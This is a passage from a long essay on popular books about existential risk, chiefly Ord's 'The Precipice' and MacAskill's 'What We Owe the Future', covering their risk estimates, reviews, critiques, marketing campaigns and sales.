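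His optimism is more convincing about pollution than about engineered viruses. If most people have good sense, they may eventually vote for cleaner air, but that wouldn't stop the loner Rees feared from releasing a virus. Failed prophecies are also weak evidence, since nobody would have survived if one of the worst had come true. Tickell also doubted the remedies, because he thought it would scarcely be practical to control scientists and engineers except in a few cases. Rees would probably have agreed.

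Turney did not dispute the warning. The odds were guesswork, but he did not find that reassuring, since many of the hazards combined a very small chance with an appalling result. He complained that Rees described a compelling problem but offered little beyond surveillance and less inequality, before turning mostly to cosmology in the later chapters.

Park thought that too much caution could cause deaths. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the next century, people could for the first time make a serious attempt to deflect it. If HIV had appeared ten years earlier, doctors could not have identified the infection until patients had full-blown AIDS, and the epidemic would have been far worse. This is a strong objection to restraining science in general, but a weaker one to Rees's proposal, which was to be careful with the few experiments that could go catastrophically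 wrong.

Neither Grayling nor King challenged Rees's odds or his remedies. King advised readers to have a stiff drink before reading the book. Grayling, a philosopher, praised it as lucid and calm and found no scaremongering in it.

### Richard Posner does the sums

The American judge Richard Posner tried to supply some of the missing arithmetic in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which concentrated on asteroids, collider accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He used a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, which Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*. Posner divided what people spend each year on avoiding a disaster by the loss it would cause. The result is roughly the annual probability at which current spending would make sense. If the true probability is much higher, people should spend more.

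Posner put the loss from an asteroid large enough to kill everyone at $600 trillion. He doubled the six billion deaths to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000. Spending on the asteroid threat was about $4 million a year, which implied a probability of about 1 in 150 million, not far below scientists' estimates. For a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, he valued each life at $2 million, for a loss of $3 quadrillion. That implied a probability of about 1 in 750 million, compared with an estimated 1 in 250,000. He concluded that people should spend more on the threat.

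That may be right, but on these figures the death of a quarter of humanity is five times as bad as the death of everyone. This is because Posner reduced the value of a life for risks below one in a million, a step Parson found wholly unpersuasive. Posner also counted only one unborn person for each person killed, whereas Sagan had counted some 500 trillion future people in total.

The collider calculations were even less reliable. If the Brookhaven machine had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of destroying the Earth, building it came out $100 million worse than not building it, but with a European team's upper limit of 1 in 500 million, it came out about $390 million better. Parson agreed that the dangers deserved more attention but thought that anyone could adjust such figures to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology,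 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked how anyone could know that society does too little about a risk of unknown size. The weakness was easier to see because Posner had shown his working, which Rees had not.

### Rees restates the odds

About ten years after the book, io9 asked Rees whether he had changed his 50/50 odds for humanity's survival. "It's about the same," he answered, but went on to talk about something that would "significantly set back civilization". He was again giving odds on a setback to civilisation rather than on human survival, the question in the headlines. In 2014 Rees said outright that he had never thought humanity would wipe itself out.

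His next book on the subject, *On the Future* (2018), is calmer. *The perils of not thinking ahead* (Stanley, 2019) describes Rees as fairly optimistic about what science could achieve and more worried about political problems. He wanted scientists to speak to the public, which he thought would influence politicians more than formal advice would. But when Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future* suggested that he had become more hopeful, Rees replied that it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out" and that we would be "lucky to avoid major setbacks to our civilization".

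"Lucky to avoid" suggests a probability above one half, so Rees may not have become more hopeful. But a major setback is milder than the end of civilisation, so the two statements are hard to compare. Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six is for an existential catastrophe, and it would match Rees's original odds if humanity never recovered from a third of the disasters he had in mind.

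## The Precipice, 2020: a one-in-six chance of catastrophe this century

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, published *The Precipice* in Britain on 5 March 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. In the interview *We're all playing Russian roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020), Ord said that he and Rees were "estimating different things", and that he thought Rees would put the chance of extinction below one in six.

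Ord worked on global poverty before he turned to existential risk. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and he helped start the effective altruism movement. He says he was slow to accept that risks to the distant future could be as urgent as suffering in the present.

### The case for protecting the future

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) begins with how young humanity is. The species is about 200,000 years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. If people avoid destroying themselves, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. In 1984, Derek Parfit, who taught Ord at Oxford, made much the same point as Schell, arguing that a nuclear war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% of people.

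Ord did not want to rely on this argument alone. He also argued that a catastrophe would kill or ruin people who are alive now. People today inherited knowledge and wealth from earlier generations and can reciprocate only by passing them on. A civilisation that gambles its whole future for short-term gain is as imprudent as a teenager who does the same. If there is no other intelligent life in the universe, nobody could take humanity's place. The effective altruism movement's online encyclopaedia entry on *The Precipice* quotes his remark that there is "already a strong moral case just from the immediate effects". Including these other arguments was sensible in a book for general readers, most of whom, judging by the survey evidence, do not regard extinction as uniquely bad.

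### Natural and human-made risks

Ord argues from humanity's long survival that nature is not very dangerous. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries, about as long as humanity has existed, would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about one in 500 million. The true risk must therefore be much lower, probably below 1 in 2,000 per century, even counting natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

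There is also direct evidence about asteroids. Astronomers believe they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and none will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Ord was surprised to learn that none of the proposed ways of deflecting asteroids would work on one that size.

The long record of survival can't be used to estimate the risk from dangers that people have created since 1945. Ord calls the period since then the Precipice, because humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom. During the Cuban missile crisis, he writes, a Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. On any of the three other submarines in the group, the captain would have needed only the political officer's consent to fire it. This one happened to be carrying the commander of the flotilla, who refused to allow the launch.

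Such a period can't last long, because at a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. Ord expects that within a few centuries people will either reduce the risk or die out.

Ord is less alarming about particular dangers than the one-in-six figure might suggest. As Jim Holt recounts in The New York Review of Books, Ord thinks that the blasts and fires of a full-scale nuclear war might kill 250 million people, and that people in places such as New Zealand would probably survive even a nuclear winter with most of their technology intact. Ord had hoped to show that climate change could not be much of an existential risk, but he found this harder than he expected because scientists could not quite rule out some extreme kinds of warming.

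Ord thinks engineered diseases are far more dangerous than natural ones because somebody might design them to kill everyone. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and wiping out their hosts doesn't help them do that.

### The table and the sum

Ord put his estimates in a single table, which gives the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source in the next hundred years. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a long podcast interview with Ord, covers most of the table, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) discusses the remaining entries.

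| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
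| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

Unaligned AI roughly means AI that is more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. The "other" human-made risks include nanotechnology, permanent dystopias, hostile aliens and extreme scientific experiments.

The simplest way to combine the estimates is to treat the dangers as independent and multiply the chances of escaping each one. Those chances are 0.9 for AI, about 0.967 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, and 0.98 for the "other" category. Their product is 0.824, and the remaining rows lower it only to 0.82. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore about 18%, close to one in six.

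Adding up the rows gives 19 percentage points, of which AI accounts for 10 and engineered pandemics for a little over three. More than a quarter of the total comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, which are the hardest for a reader to check. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and all natural risks together add up to about a third of one point. A reader who sets the AI risk to zero but accepts every other estimate gets a total of about 9%.

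Ord multiplied two guesses to get his 10% figure for AI. He gave a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than themselves this century, in line with what AI researchers expected at the time. If they do, he gave a 20% chance that humanity will lose control of its future. He acknowledged that this was the most speculative case for a major risk in the book. Bellato, a reviewer of *The Precipice* with no connection to effective altruism, found Ord sober about most dangers but thought he tended to "mystify" AI.

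### What one in six means

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the estimates in the table were his own subjective ones, and that he did not expect the book to compel anyone to accept them. He gave numbers because words such as "serious" are too vague. People wear seat belts to guard against a risk of around one in a million, so "serious" could describe that risk too. He thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole book about existential risk without telling readers how large a risk he meant.

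The figures also allow for people's efforts to protect themselves. Ord expected that near misses and better arguments would eventually persuade governments to act. If governments kept mostly ignoring the dangers, he would put the risk at about one in three. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove before pulling the trigger. He wondered whether one in three should be the headline figure, since that is roughly how much risk people could eliminate if they tried hard enough.

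Ord dates a catastrophe from when it becomes unavoidable, so one in six is not the chance that everyone will be dead by 2120. If warming passed a point of no return in 2110 and civilisation collapsed for good in 2300, the catastrophe would count as happening in 2110.

This distinction was no easier to preserve than Rees's. Even Ord's allies, Wiblin and his colleagues, introduced their interview by giving humanity a one-in-six chance of "being extinguished this century". Ord himself told Lofthouse that there was "a very appreciable chance that this is the end". AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) was more careful, explaining that disasters that kill billions without ending humanity's prospects are probably much more likely than the ones in Ord's table.

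### Safety first, then a long reflection

Ord wants humanity to begin by reaching what he calls existential security, a state in which the risk is low and stays low. People could then spend perhaps centuries working out what kind of future would be best, a period he calls the Long Reflection. They should wait until afterwards to try to bring that future about, which might involve settling other galaxies. Humanity has time to do this because, although the expansion of the universe puts some galaxies out of reach every year, Ord calculates that each year of delay loses only about one part in five billion of what we could reach.

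His proposals for the present are much more modest. He wants governments to restart nuclear arms control and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders for dangerous sequences. He also wants more money for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ warfare, which had four staff and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Unlike Bill Joy, he does not ask people to give up whole technologies, because he thinks humanity will need them to flourish.

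In a warm *Spectator* review, *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, Chivers (2020) found some of this "woolly", since Ord often recommended prudence without explaining how billions of people would coordinate to practise it. Sparrow, in *Defending the far future*, went further and accused Ord of lacking the courage of his convictions about AI. Ord says that a ban would fail because a few rogue developers could ignore it. Sparrow points out that they could ignore regulations too, and would have most reason to do so when the regulations got in the way of profit or national interest. If Ord believes that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ruining the future, "proceed with caution" seems a mild response.

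The philosopher Theron Pummer admired the book but doubted that ethical questions could be left to the Long Reflection. Some philosophers think it is bad to create a miserable life but not good in itself to create a happy one. On that view, a peaceful extinction might be no great loss, while a permanent dystopia would be terrible. Governments that held it would work harder to prevent lasting tyranny and less hard to prevent extinction. Ord replies that people who are unsure should keep their options open, because extinction is irreversible. Pummer answers that a dystopia could be irreversible too.

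### Published into a pandemic

In the text, which he finished in 2019, Ord warned about diseases that cross from bats to humans, and the book came out as one was spreading around the world. Supporters had planned a fairly ordinary launch. In *Toby Ord's 'The Precipice' is published!*, matthew.vandermerwe (2020), who had worked on the book with Ord for 18 months, offered the opening chapters free to people who joined a newsletter and asked readers to talk about the book with friends and family. The American edition and the audiobook, which Ord read himself, followed on 24 March.

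By then Ord could not travel to promote it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has many readers in the effective altruism movement, wrote that Ord's publicist had asked him to help spread the word because the newspapers that would normally cover the book were busy with the pandemic. But the pandemic also gave editors a reason to run the parts about disease. *The Guardian* printed an extract on pandemics, which was the most-read article on its American site on launch day. No one can say whether the timing gained the book more readers than it lost.

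Neither the publisher nor Ord seems to have released sales figures. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, of which Ord was a trustee, has given away copies for years. The page 80,000 Hours' *The Precipice* offers a free copy to anyone who joins the charity's newsletter. The book is still listed in the 80,000 Hours giveaway terms, which don't include the total number of copies given away.

Alexander's own review was enthusiastic. He had expected an alarmist book, and was struck by how often Ord rebutted bad reasons for worrying. Ord says, for instance, that losing every honeybee and other pollinator would reduce global crop production by only 3 to 8%. Alexander found most of the numbers in the table surprisingly low, and expected people who followed the subject to be delighted that humanity had a five-in-six chance of getting through the century.

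Some reviewers were less careful than Ord. Tom Chivers opened his review with a nuclear close call in Okinawa in 1962, when an officer reportedly sent men to shoot a colleague if he tried to launch his missiles. Chivers told the story as fact, though it rests on one airman's claim. *My review of Tom Chivers’ review of Toby Ord’s The Precipice* criticises him for this and warns that overdramatic statements about uncertain matters can backfire.

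### How much to give up for the future

Holt called *The Precipice* an admirable book but thought Ord's reasoning could make the living "moral slaves" to the future. He illustrated this with a simple model in which every century of civilisation has the same value. If the risk stays at one in six per century, humanity can expect to last six centuries. Permanently halving the risk raises this to twelve. Removing all human-made risks would leave only natural ones, at 1 in 10,000 per century, and raise the expected span to ten thousand centuries. The safer people become, the more they gain from each further cut in risk, so on this reasoning they should eventually spend almost everything they have on safety.

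The huge gains in this model come from assuming that the reduction in risk is permanent. If people halve the risk this century but it then returns to one in six, the expected future grows from six centuries to six and a half. The extra half-century of civilisation is worth a great deal, but it wouldn't justify unlimited sacrifice. Ord's argument that reducing risk has enormous value therefore depends on existential security being achievable.

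Sparrow was more concerned about what readers might neglect. Ord says even 20°C of warming would probably not cause extinction, although it would be a tragedy without parallel. Sparrow found this "small comfort" when about 1°C had already brought serious disasters. A reader who looks only at Ord's table sees AI rated a hundred times as dangerous as climate change, though Ord never claimed climate change was unimportant. The comparison leaves out the harm that warming could do without destroying humanity's long-term potential.

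### Guesswork and motive

Reviewers who disliked the number mostly objected that nobody could know it. A reviewer for the Washington Legal Foundation, in *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction?* (2020), allowed that an astronomer can say something respectable about the death of the Sun, but wrote that anyone who announces a one-in-six chance of the world soon ending "has not a clue what he's talking about". Earlier estimates varied widely, which gives this complaint some support. According to Holt, Carl Sagan put the chance of extinction within a century at 60% in 1980. The futurist Bruce Tonn thought it was probably between one in tens of millions and one in tens of billions.

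Much of the disagreement is about what probability to start from when there is little evidence. A sceptic starts with a tiny probability and raises it only when strong evidence arrives. Ord starts with an overall impression, including the impressions of experts, and adjusts it. With plenty of data the two methods would give similar answers, but there was little data on AI, so the starting point largely determined the result. The sceptic's method requires strong evidence, but nobody can collect a track record of human extinctions. Ord's method relies partly on experts' impressions, which may be poor.

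Ord wrote beside the table that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird, who thought the book excellent, joked that this sounded "remarkably un-uncertain" for such a topic. The total risk would be about 6% if every estimate in the table were three times too high, and about 47% if every estimate were three times too low. *Critical Review of The Precipice* quotes Ord as admitting that the total is very sensitive to the top few risks, which are "among the least well understood".

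Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, wrote in Salon's *Selling “longtermism”* in 2022 that Ord had pulled the figure out of a hat, and suspected that he chose it for its effect. One in six is memorable because it matches the odds in Russian roulette. Rees had used the same image in 2003, and it undoubtedly makes good publicity. Torres thought the figure was also high enough to attract money and attention, but low enough that people would not give up hope.

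But Torres offered no evidence that Ord had started with the total and worked backwards. The estimates in the table do combine to roughly one in six. If Ord had wanted the most effective warning, he could have led with his estimate of one in three, or exaggerated the risks from nuclear war and climate change, which more readers already feared. He wasn't after the income from the book either, since he gave the whole advance and all the royalties to charities that work to protect the long-term future. The charge is also hard to test, because one in four or one in ten would also have been alarming without seeming hopeless. Ord may have rounded towards a memorable figure, but that would be a much smaller fault than inventing one.

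Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, objected more specifically to the engineered-pandemic estimate of 1 in 30. Thorstad, a philosopher who has written a long series of posts against high estimates of existential risk, opened with Ord's remark that cheaper biotechnology could make the pool of people able to cause a catastrophe "thousands or millions of times larger". Rees had argued much the same. Thorstad argued that this kind of evidence falls well short of supporting Ord's estimate.

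Thorstad has a point. More people with dangerous skills would probably mean more attacks, but to end humanity's prospects a disease has to do far more than kill millions. It must reach remote islands and get past every quarantine, or do so much damage that the survivors never rebuild. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would be very difficult for even a pathogen made more dangerous in the laboratory to kill everyone. Armies have the resources to do worse but seldom a reason to wipe out their own side, while cults that may want to kill everyone have much less money and skill. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his figure for natural ones, and he didn't show how he got from one to the other. Thorstad may have overstated his own case when he said that most experts were deeply sceptical, since a reader complained that he had cited only one group of health researchers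 and one expert panel.

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (June 2026) raised a statistical problem with the whole table. The top item in a ranking of uncertain estimates tends to be an overestimate, an effect called the "optimizer's curse". If ten dangers each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and a forecaster's estimates are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, at least one estimate will almost certainly be too high, and that danger will top the list at 1 in 100. Anyone who acts on the top of the list will then be relying on an overestimate, even though the forecaster has no bias towards alarm.

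In a typical run of titotal's simulation, the estimate for the top-ranked danger was more than 50,000 times too high. Correcting Ord's AI figure by that factor would reduce it from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 500,000, only twice his figure for asteroids and comets. The result depends heavily on how large the errors are. If Ord is right that his estimates are within a factor of three, the curse can't inflate any of them by more than that. titotal described the answer as highly uncertain and said the post was not a rigorous scientific article. The simulation gives good reason to distrust the exact ranking but little reason to believe any particular replacement.

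In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor noted that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority, but argued that such forecasts are far too unreliable to justify that decision. Ord's number is more useful for examining disagreements than for setting policy. He wrote down each part of it, so a reader who disagrees can see which part to change and what difference it makes.

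### The Precipice Revisited

Ord discussed the table again in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk to effective altruists on 4 February 2024. He said that the existential risk from climate change had fallen because extreme warming, the source of much of that risk, now looked less likely. The world was no longer heading for the worst emissions path that scientists had modelled, and they had narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

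Ord thought nuclear risk had risen. In the book he had called a war between great powers this decade "almost unthinkable". Russia then invaded Ukraine, and the last major treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in February 2026. A foundation that had provided about 45% of the money for work on reducing nuclear dangers had also stopped funding that work.

Companies developed several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. But the unity Ord had expected from humanity against a clear and present danger lasted only a few months, and Britain and the United States then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

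Ord's view of AI had changed most in its details. The systems he had worried about in 2019 learned by playing games to win, and had no information about human values. Language models were trained on an enormous amount of text about those values, so the problem was now "making them care". He also thought that without some new approach these models might level off near the best human performance, a level that AI systems have since passed in some fields. The race between large technology companies alarmed him, but he was encouraged by how seriously governments had begun to take the danger.

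Ord gave no new probabilities. He explained that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had moved that far. This is honest, but it makes the table a coarse way to follow events. The existential risk from nuclear war could double and still round to 1 in 1,000. Even a modest change in the AI estimate matters to the total, though. Someone who now thinks that AI more intelligent than people is almost certain this century, and who keeps Ord's one-in-five chance of losing control, would put the AI risk at 20% and the total at about 27%.

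## What We Owe the Future, 2022: the book and its launch campaign

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in the United States on 16 August 2022 and in Britain on 1 September. MacAskill, who had helped Toby Ord start the effective altruism movement, could travel to promote his book, as Ord could not for *The Precipice*. He wanted it to change how society thinks about the interests of future generations, as Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) had done for animals. He and his team spent months preparing the launch, aiming mainly for the New York Times bestseller list.

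### The argument

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that people's moral worth doesn't depend on when they live, just as it doesn't depend on where they live. In one of his examples, someone who breaks a glass bottle on a forest path should pick up the pieces so that a child doesn't cut herself. The blogger Scott Alexander, retelling the example in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, says most people would give the same answer even if the child wouldn't come along for a thousand years. MacAskill thought this was common sense. He pointed out in a BBC essay, excerpted in Hot Air's *What is longtermism and why does it matter?* (2022), that people already worry about what nuclear waste will do to others.

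There may also be a great many future people. If the population stays about the same and humanity lasts another 500 million years, roughly 50 quadrillion people are still to come. MacAskill tried to convey this number with rows of small human figures, each representing ten billion people. He stopped after five pages because showing everyone would have taken about 20,000.

Many readers could accept both points and still doubt that anyone can help people so far in the future. MacAskill spent most of the book addressing this doubt. He later said that he wrote the middle chapters for someone who thinks it is crazy to suppose we can improve the long-term future, not to rank the ways of improving it.

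One way is to survive, as Schell, Sagan and Ord had argued. MacAskill thought it would be hard to kill everyone, and he was fairly hopeful that survivors could rebuild even after a catastrophe that killed 99% of people. They would have the seeds of modern crops and know that farming was possible. He was less sure that they could build factories again, because people have already burned most of the easy-to-reach coal. He wanted to leave the rest in the ground, partly as a reserve for anyone who has to start over.

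MacAskill also worried that technological progress might stop. People can now make nuclear and biological weapons but can't reliably defend against them, so it would be dangerous to stay at this level for long. Ord had similarly argued that humanity can't run a high risk of catastrophe for many centuries and expect to survive.

In the least familiar part of the book, MacAskill argued that the values of one period can become fixed and shape life for centuries, as the teachings of Confucius did in China. His main example of a lasting improvement is the abolition of slavery. Slavery was still very profitable when Britain turned against it, and between 1807 and 1867 the British spent almost 2% of their national income on suppressing the slave trade. He took this as evidence that campaigners brought about abolition and that economic change alone would not have ended slavery, though he acknowledged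 that historians disagree. He thought advanced AI made the question of values more urgent because whoever controls it might be able to make their values permanent.

This is the main difference from a book about extinction alone. The goal of preventing extinction gives no reason to care whether the survivors are free or enslaved. Ord also counted a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but he gave it much less space. Only one of MacAskill's ten chapters is about extinction. Some effective altruists would have preferred a simpler warning about the next few decades. MacAskill replied that people could talk about both those dangers and future generations.

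MacAskill's book says almost nothing about one of the stranger parts of longtermism, the possibility of vast digital populations. In 2021 he and Hilary Greaves had estimated that the Milky Way could hold 10<sup>45</sup> digital people, conscious beings who would live inside computers. When someone on Reddit asked whether the book covered the subject, MacAskill answered that he had wanted to discuss it but had run out of space. Émile Torres, writing in Salon, suspected that he was afraid of sounding too weird. The subject wasn't entirely hidden, since the publisher told readers to prepare for a planet where the most sophisticated beings were digital. But the huge numbers make the argument look more extreme, and Torres may be right that this was one reason for omitting them.

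### How the pre-orders worked

In March 2022 MacAskill asked effective altruists to order the book five months early. On a page called *What We Owe The Future EA April pre order campaign*, his team explained that many bestseller lists count pre-orders as first-week sales. If 500 people pre-order a book every week for twenty weeks, it begins its first week with 10,000 sales. In the week of MacAskill's American launch, that would have earned second place in Publishers Weekly's chart of new books, *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2022), while 500 sales would not have come close.

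Early orders also influence shops. A bookseller who thinks a title is just another philosophy book buys a few copies and doesn't display them. Strong pre-orders suggest that the book will sell, so the shop buys more and promotes it. The team had in mind the disappointment of 2014, when Amazon ran out of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* soon after it came out because a tweet by Elon Musk had created more demand than the shop could meet.

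The team wanted the book on the New York Times bestseller list because readers use the list to choose books and journalists use it to choose guests. They cited a 2004 study in which appearing on the list increased sales by 57% for first-time authors and by 13 or 14% for books in general over their first year. MacAskill had already published *Doing Good Better*, so the lower figure was the relevant one, which means about 7,000 more copies for a book that would otherwise sell 50,000. Those extra sales alone would hardly justify months of work, and the team seems to have cared more about the press coverage.

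Abie Rohrig, who ran the publicity and posted online as abier, told supporters that a hardcover was more useful than an e-book, because the hardcover list got more attention and the combined print and e-book list was harder to get onto. Orders from outside the United States did not count towards the New York Times list, but they did count towards the buyer's national one. It also helped if people used different shops. Rohrig shared a code for 25% off at Barnes & Noble, since $30 was a lot to pay for a book that would not be out until August.

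Compilers of bestseller lists watch for bulk orders, which are weak evidence of how many people want to read a book. The campaign's organisers told supporters that "organic" sales were critical until publication, meaning orders of no more than 20 copies from individual accounts, with no giveaway or reimbursement. They planned to save large giveaways, like those for *The Precipice*, until after the launch.

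Some sales were still bulk orders. When the book reached the New York Times bestseller list, the newspaper printed a dagger beside it to show that some shops had reported such orders. Rohrig's team explained that MacAskill was speaking at events whose organisers had bought copies for everyone attending, and that university groups had placed large orders for their autumn reading groups. The publisher had planned a print run suited to an ordinary philosophy book, and these early orders helped persuade it to print more. The team said that bulk purchases made up a minority of sales, though one supporter pointed out that this could mean 1% or nearly half.

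The pre-order campaign makes the bestseller list a poor measure of public interest, although publishers often encourage pre-orders and the organisers discussed their plans in public. Alexander ordered his copy because the movement's leaders asked everyone to, and had forgotten about it by the time it arrived. He did read it, but he called his copy a by-product of the marketing campaign. Other loyal supporters presumably already accepted the book's argument when they bought it.

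### A summer of publicity

The team began appealing to the wider public in mid-June, eight weeks before the American launch. They asked supporters which influential people should receive the book and which shows MacAskill should go on, and considered handing out bookmarks at conferences with a code people could scan to order it. By August he seemed to be getting wide press coverage. *Time* put effective altruism on its cover, and *The New Yorker* published a profile of about 10,000 words by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who had spent several days with him. *The Long Long Long Run*, in *Democracy*, called the book's publication the "splashiest arrival of a philosophy book in recent memory".

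An admirer of the book kept a list of its coverage, which by 23 September included 21 podcasts, 32 articles and 8 other items, such as videos and a question-and-answer session on Reddit. MacAskill had written or co-written seven of the articles, including essays for *The New York Times*, the BBC, *The Atlantic* and *Foreign Affairs* and an extract in *Wired*. One of the "other" items was the publisher's own page about the book, so the 61 items were not all independent judgements of it. The list also included several hostile pieces, but missed at least one more.

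MacAskill's own essays were a sensible use of the launch. Far more people read newspapers than buy philosophy books, and an editor who would never commission an article about people living a million years from now might take one from a writer with a new book. Alexander joked that the real purpose of writing a book is to give a publicist something to offer journalists and talk shows, and he called MacAskill "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare" by that standard.

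Musk gave the book its most famous endorsement, recommending it as "a close match for my philosophy". This certainly brought it attention, but if the book matched what Musk already believed, it had not persuaded him of much. The praise was also easy for critics to attack. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* argued that longtermism commanded attention because of support like this from the world's richest person, not because its case was compelling.

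Torres objected to the whole campaign, and in the September Salon article called it a "media blitz" intended to sell longtermism to the public after years of quietly trying to influence governments and billionaires. Torres quoted effective altruists discussing how to make a good impression, and noted that MacAskill, while promoting the book, directed donors to a fund run by an organisation he had co-founded. Readers were entitled to know about that connection. The complaint about marketing is weaker, because most movements think about how they look to outsiders, and careful presentation is not evidence that an argument is false.

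### Did the campaign cost $10 million?

Torres (2022) said in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* that the book had a promotional budget of roughly $10 million. The article appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 22 November, while newspapers were heavily covering the collapse of FTX. At least one reader took the figure as fact and asked in the comments how MacAskill had got $10 million to promote the book.

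Torres gave more detail in another article, which weakened the claim. An unnamed person with direct knowledge had said that MacAskill hired several public relations firms, one of them for $12,000 a month. According to the same person, his team had "floated" $10 million as a ceiling for the whole budget, with some of the money coming from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of effective altruism. A suggested ceiling does not show how much the team budgeted or spent.

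Effective altruists who discussed the $10 million figure online could trace it only to Torres. One had complained that the campaign cost millions, but withdrew the point after finding no other source. A second calculated that at $12,000 a month per firm, MacAskill would have had to hire nearly 140 firms for six months to spend that much, and suggested that somebody had added a zero. Another thought an author who believed a book was important could reasonably spend a lot on marketing it.

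The calculation about the 140 firms is less decisive than it sounds, because it covers only publicists' fees, and a launch also requires spending on advertisements, events, videos, staff and free copies. Even so, it is hard to reach $10 million. Buying 100,000 hardcovers at the full price of $30 would have cost only $3 million.

Someone who had worked on the book complained to the *Bulletin* about a different claim in the article, Torres's statement that five researchers named in the acknowledgements were never consulted. This person said that the team had contacted four of the five, among 106 experts whose comments it sought, and that the article should not have kept the claim. The complaint didn't mention the budget, so it neither confirms nor refutes the figure. The campaign was clearly well funded, but the only evidence that it cost anything like $10 million is one anonymous remark about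 a possible limit.

### How many copies it sold

The best-known sales figure comes from Alexander, who wrote that the book had sold "only 100,000 copies in the whole world", a line quoted in an index of his blog under *What We Owe The Future*. He gave no source for the figure in that passage, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he was arguing that effective altruism was too small a movement for its effects to show up in regional statistics. He also called the book the most popular one on the subject.

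In the United States, the book sold 2,597 hardcovers in the week ending 27 August, according to Publishers Weekly, citing BookScan sales data. That brought the total to 14,013, so about 11,400 copies had sold by the end of launch week. If most of those were launch-week sales, as the pre-order plan intended, sales then fell by more than three-quarters.

The book did not appear among the 25 titles in the magazine's chart for launch week, although sales of 11,400 copies would have put it second. There is a similar discrepancy for a memoir by Senator Tim Scott. The magazine listed it as new to the chart in a week when it sold 7,946 copies, but its total was already 24,029. Some shops may have reported their sales late, or the magazine may have left out bulk orders.

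The campaign achieved its main goal. LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2022) shows the book at number 7 on the 4 September list, which covered sales in launch week. It was number 10 a week later, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2022), and number 12 on 18 September, according to LibraryAware. By 25 September it had dropped out of the top 15.

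Three weeks on the list is an excellent result for a work of moral philosophy, but it doesn't require a mass readership. Jared Kushner's White House memoir, published a week later, sold 46,368 copies in its first week. US hardcover sales also exclude e-books, audiobooks and foreign sales, so a worldwide total of 100,000 is plausible, though these figures can't confirm it. Even if Americans had bought all 100,000 copies, that would be about one for every 3,300 people in the country. Most people who heard of longtermism that summer must have learned of it from an article, podcast or video.

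### After FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a year after investors had valued it at $40 billion. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also founded the trading firm Alameda Research. When someone leaked Alameda's balance sheet, worried FTX customers tried to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them all because it had misused their deposits. In *While Crypto Bro scammed clients, reporters scammed readers*, Paul reported losses of at least $1 billion in customers' funds and blamed journalists for their flattering coverage of Bankman-Fried.

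The collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's company, was disastrous for MacAskill. According to a summary of a later interview, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, he had brought Bankman-Fried into effective altruism in 2012, and in 2022 he was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, through which Bankman-Fried gave money to longtermist projects. During the book's launch, journalists could cite Bankman-Fried as proof that longtermism was attracting a lot of money. After the collapse, they wanted to know how MacAskill had misjudged a man he had known for a decade.

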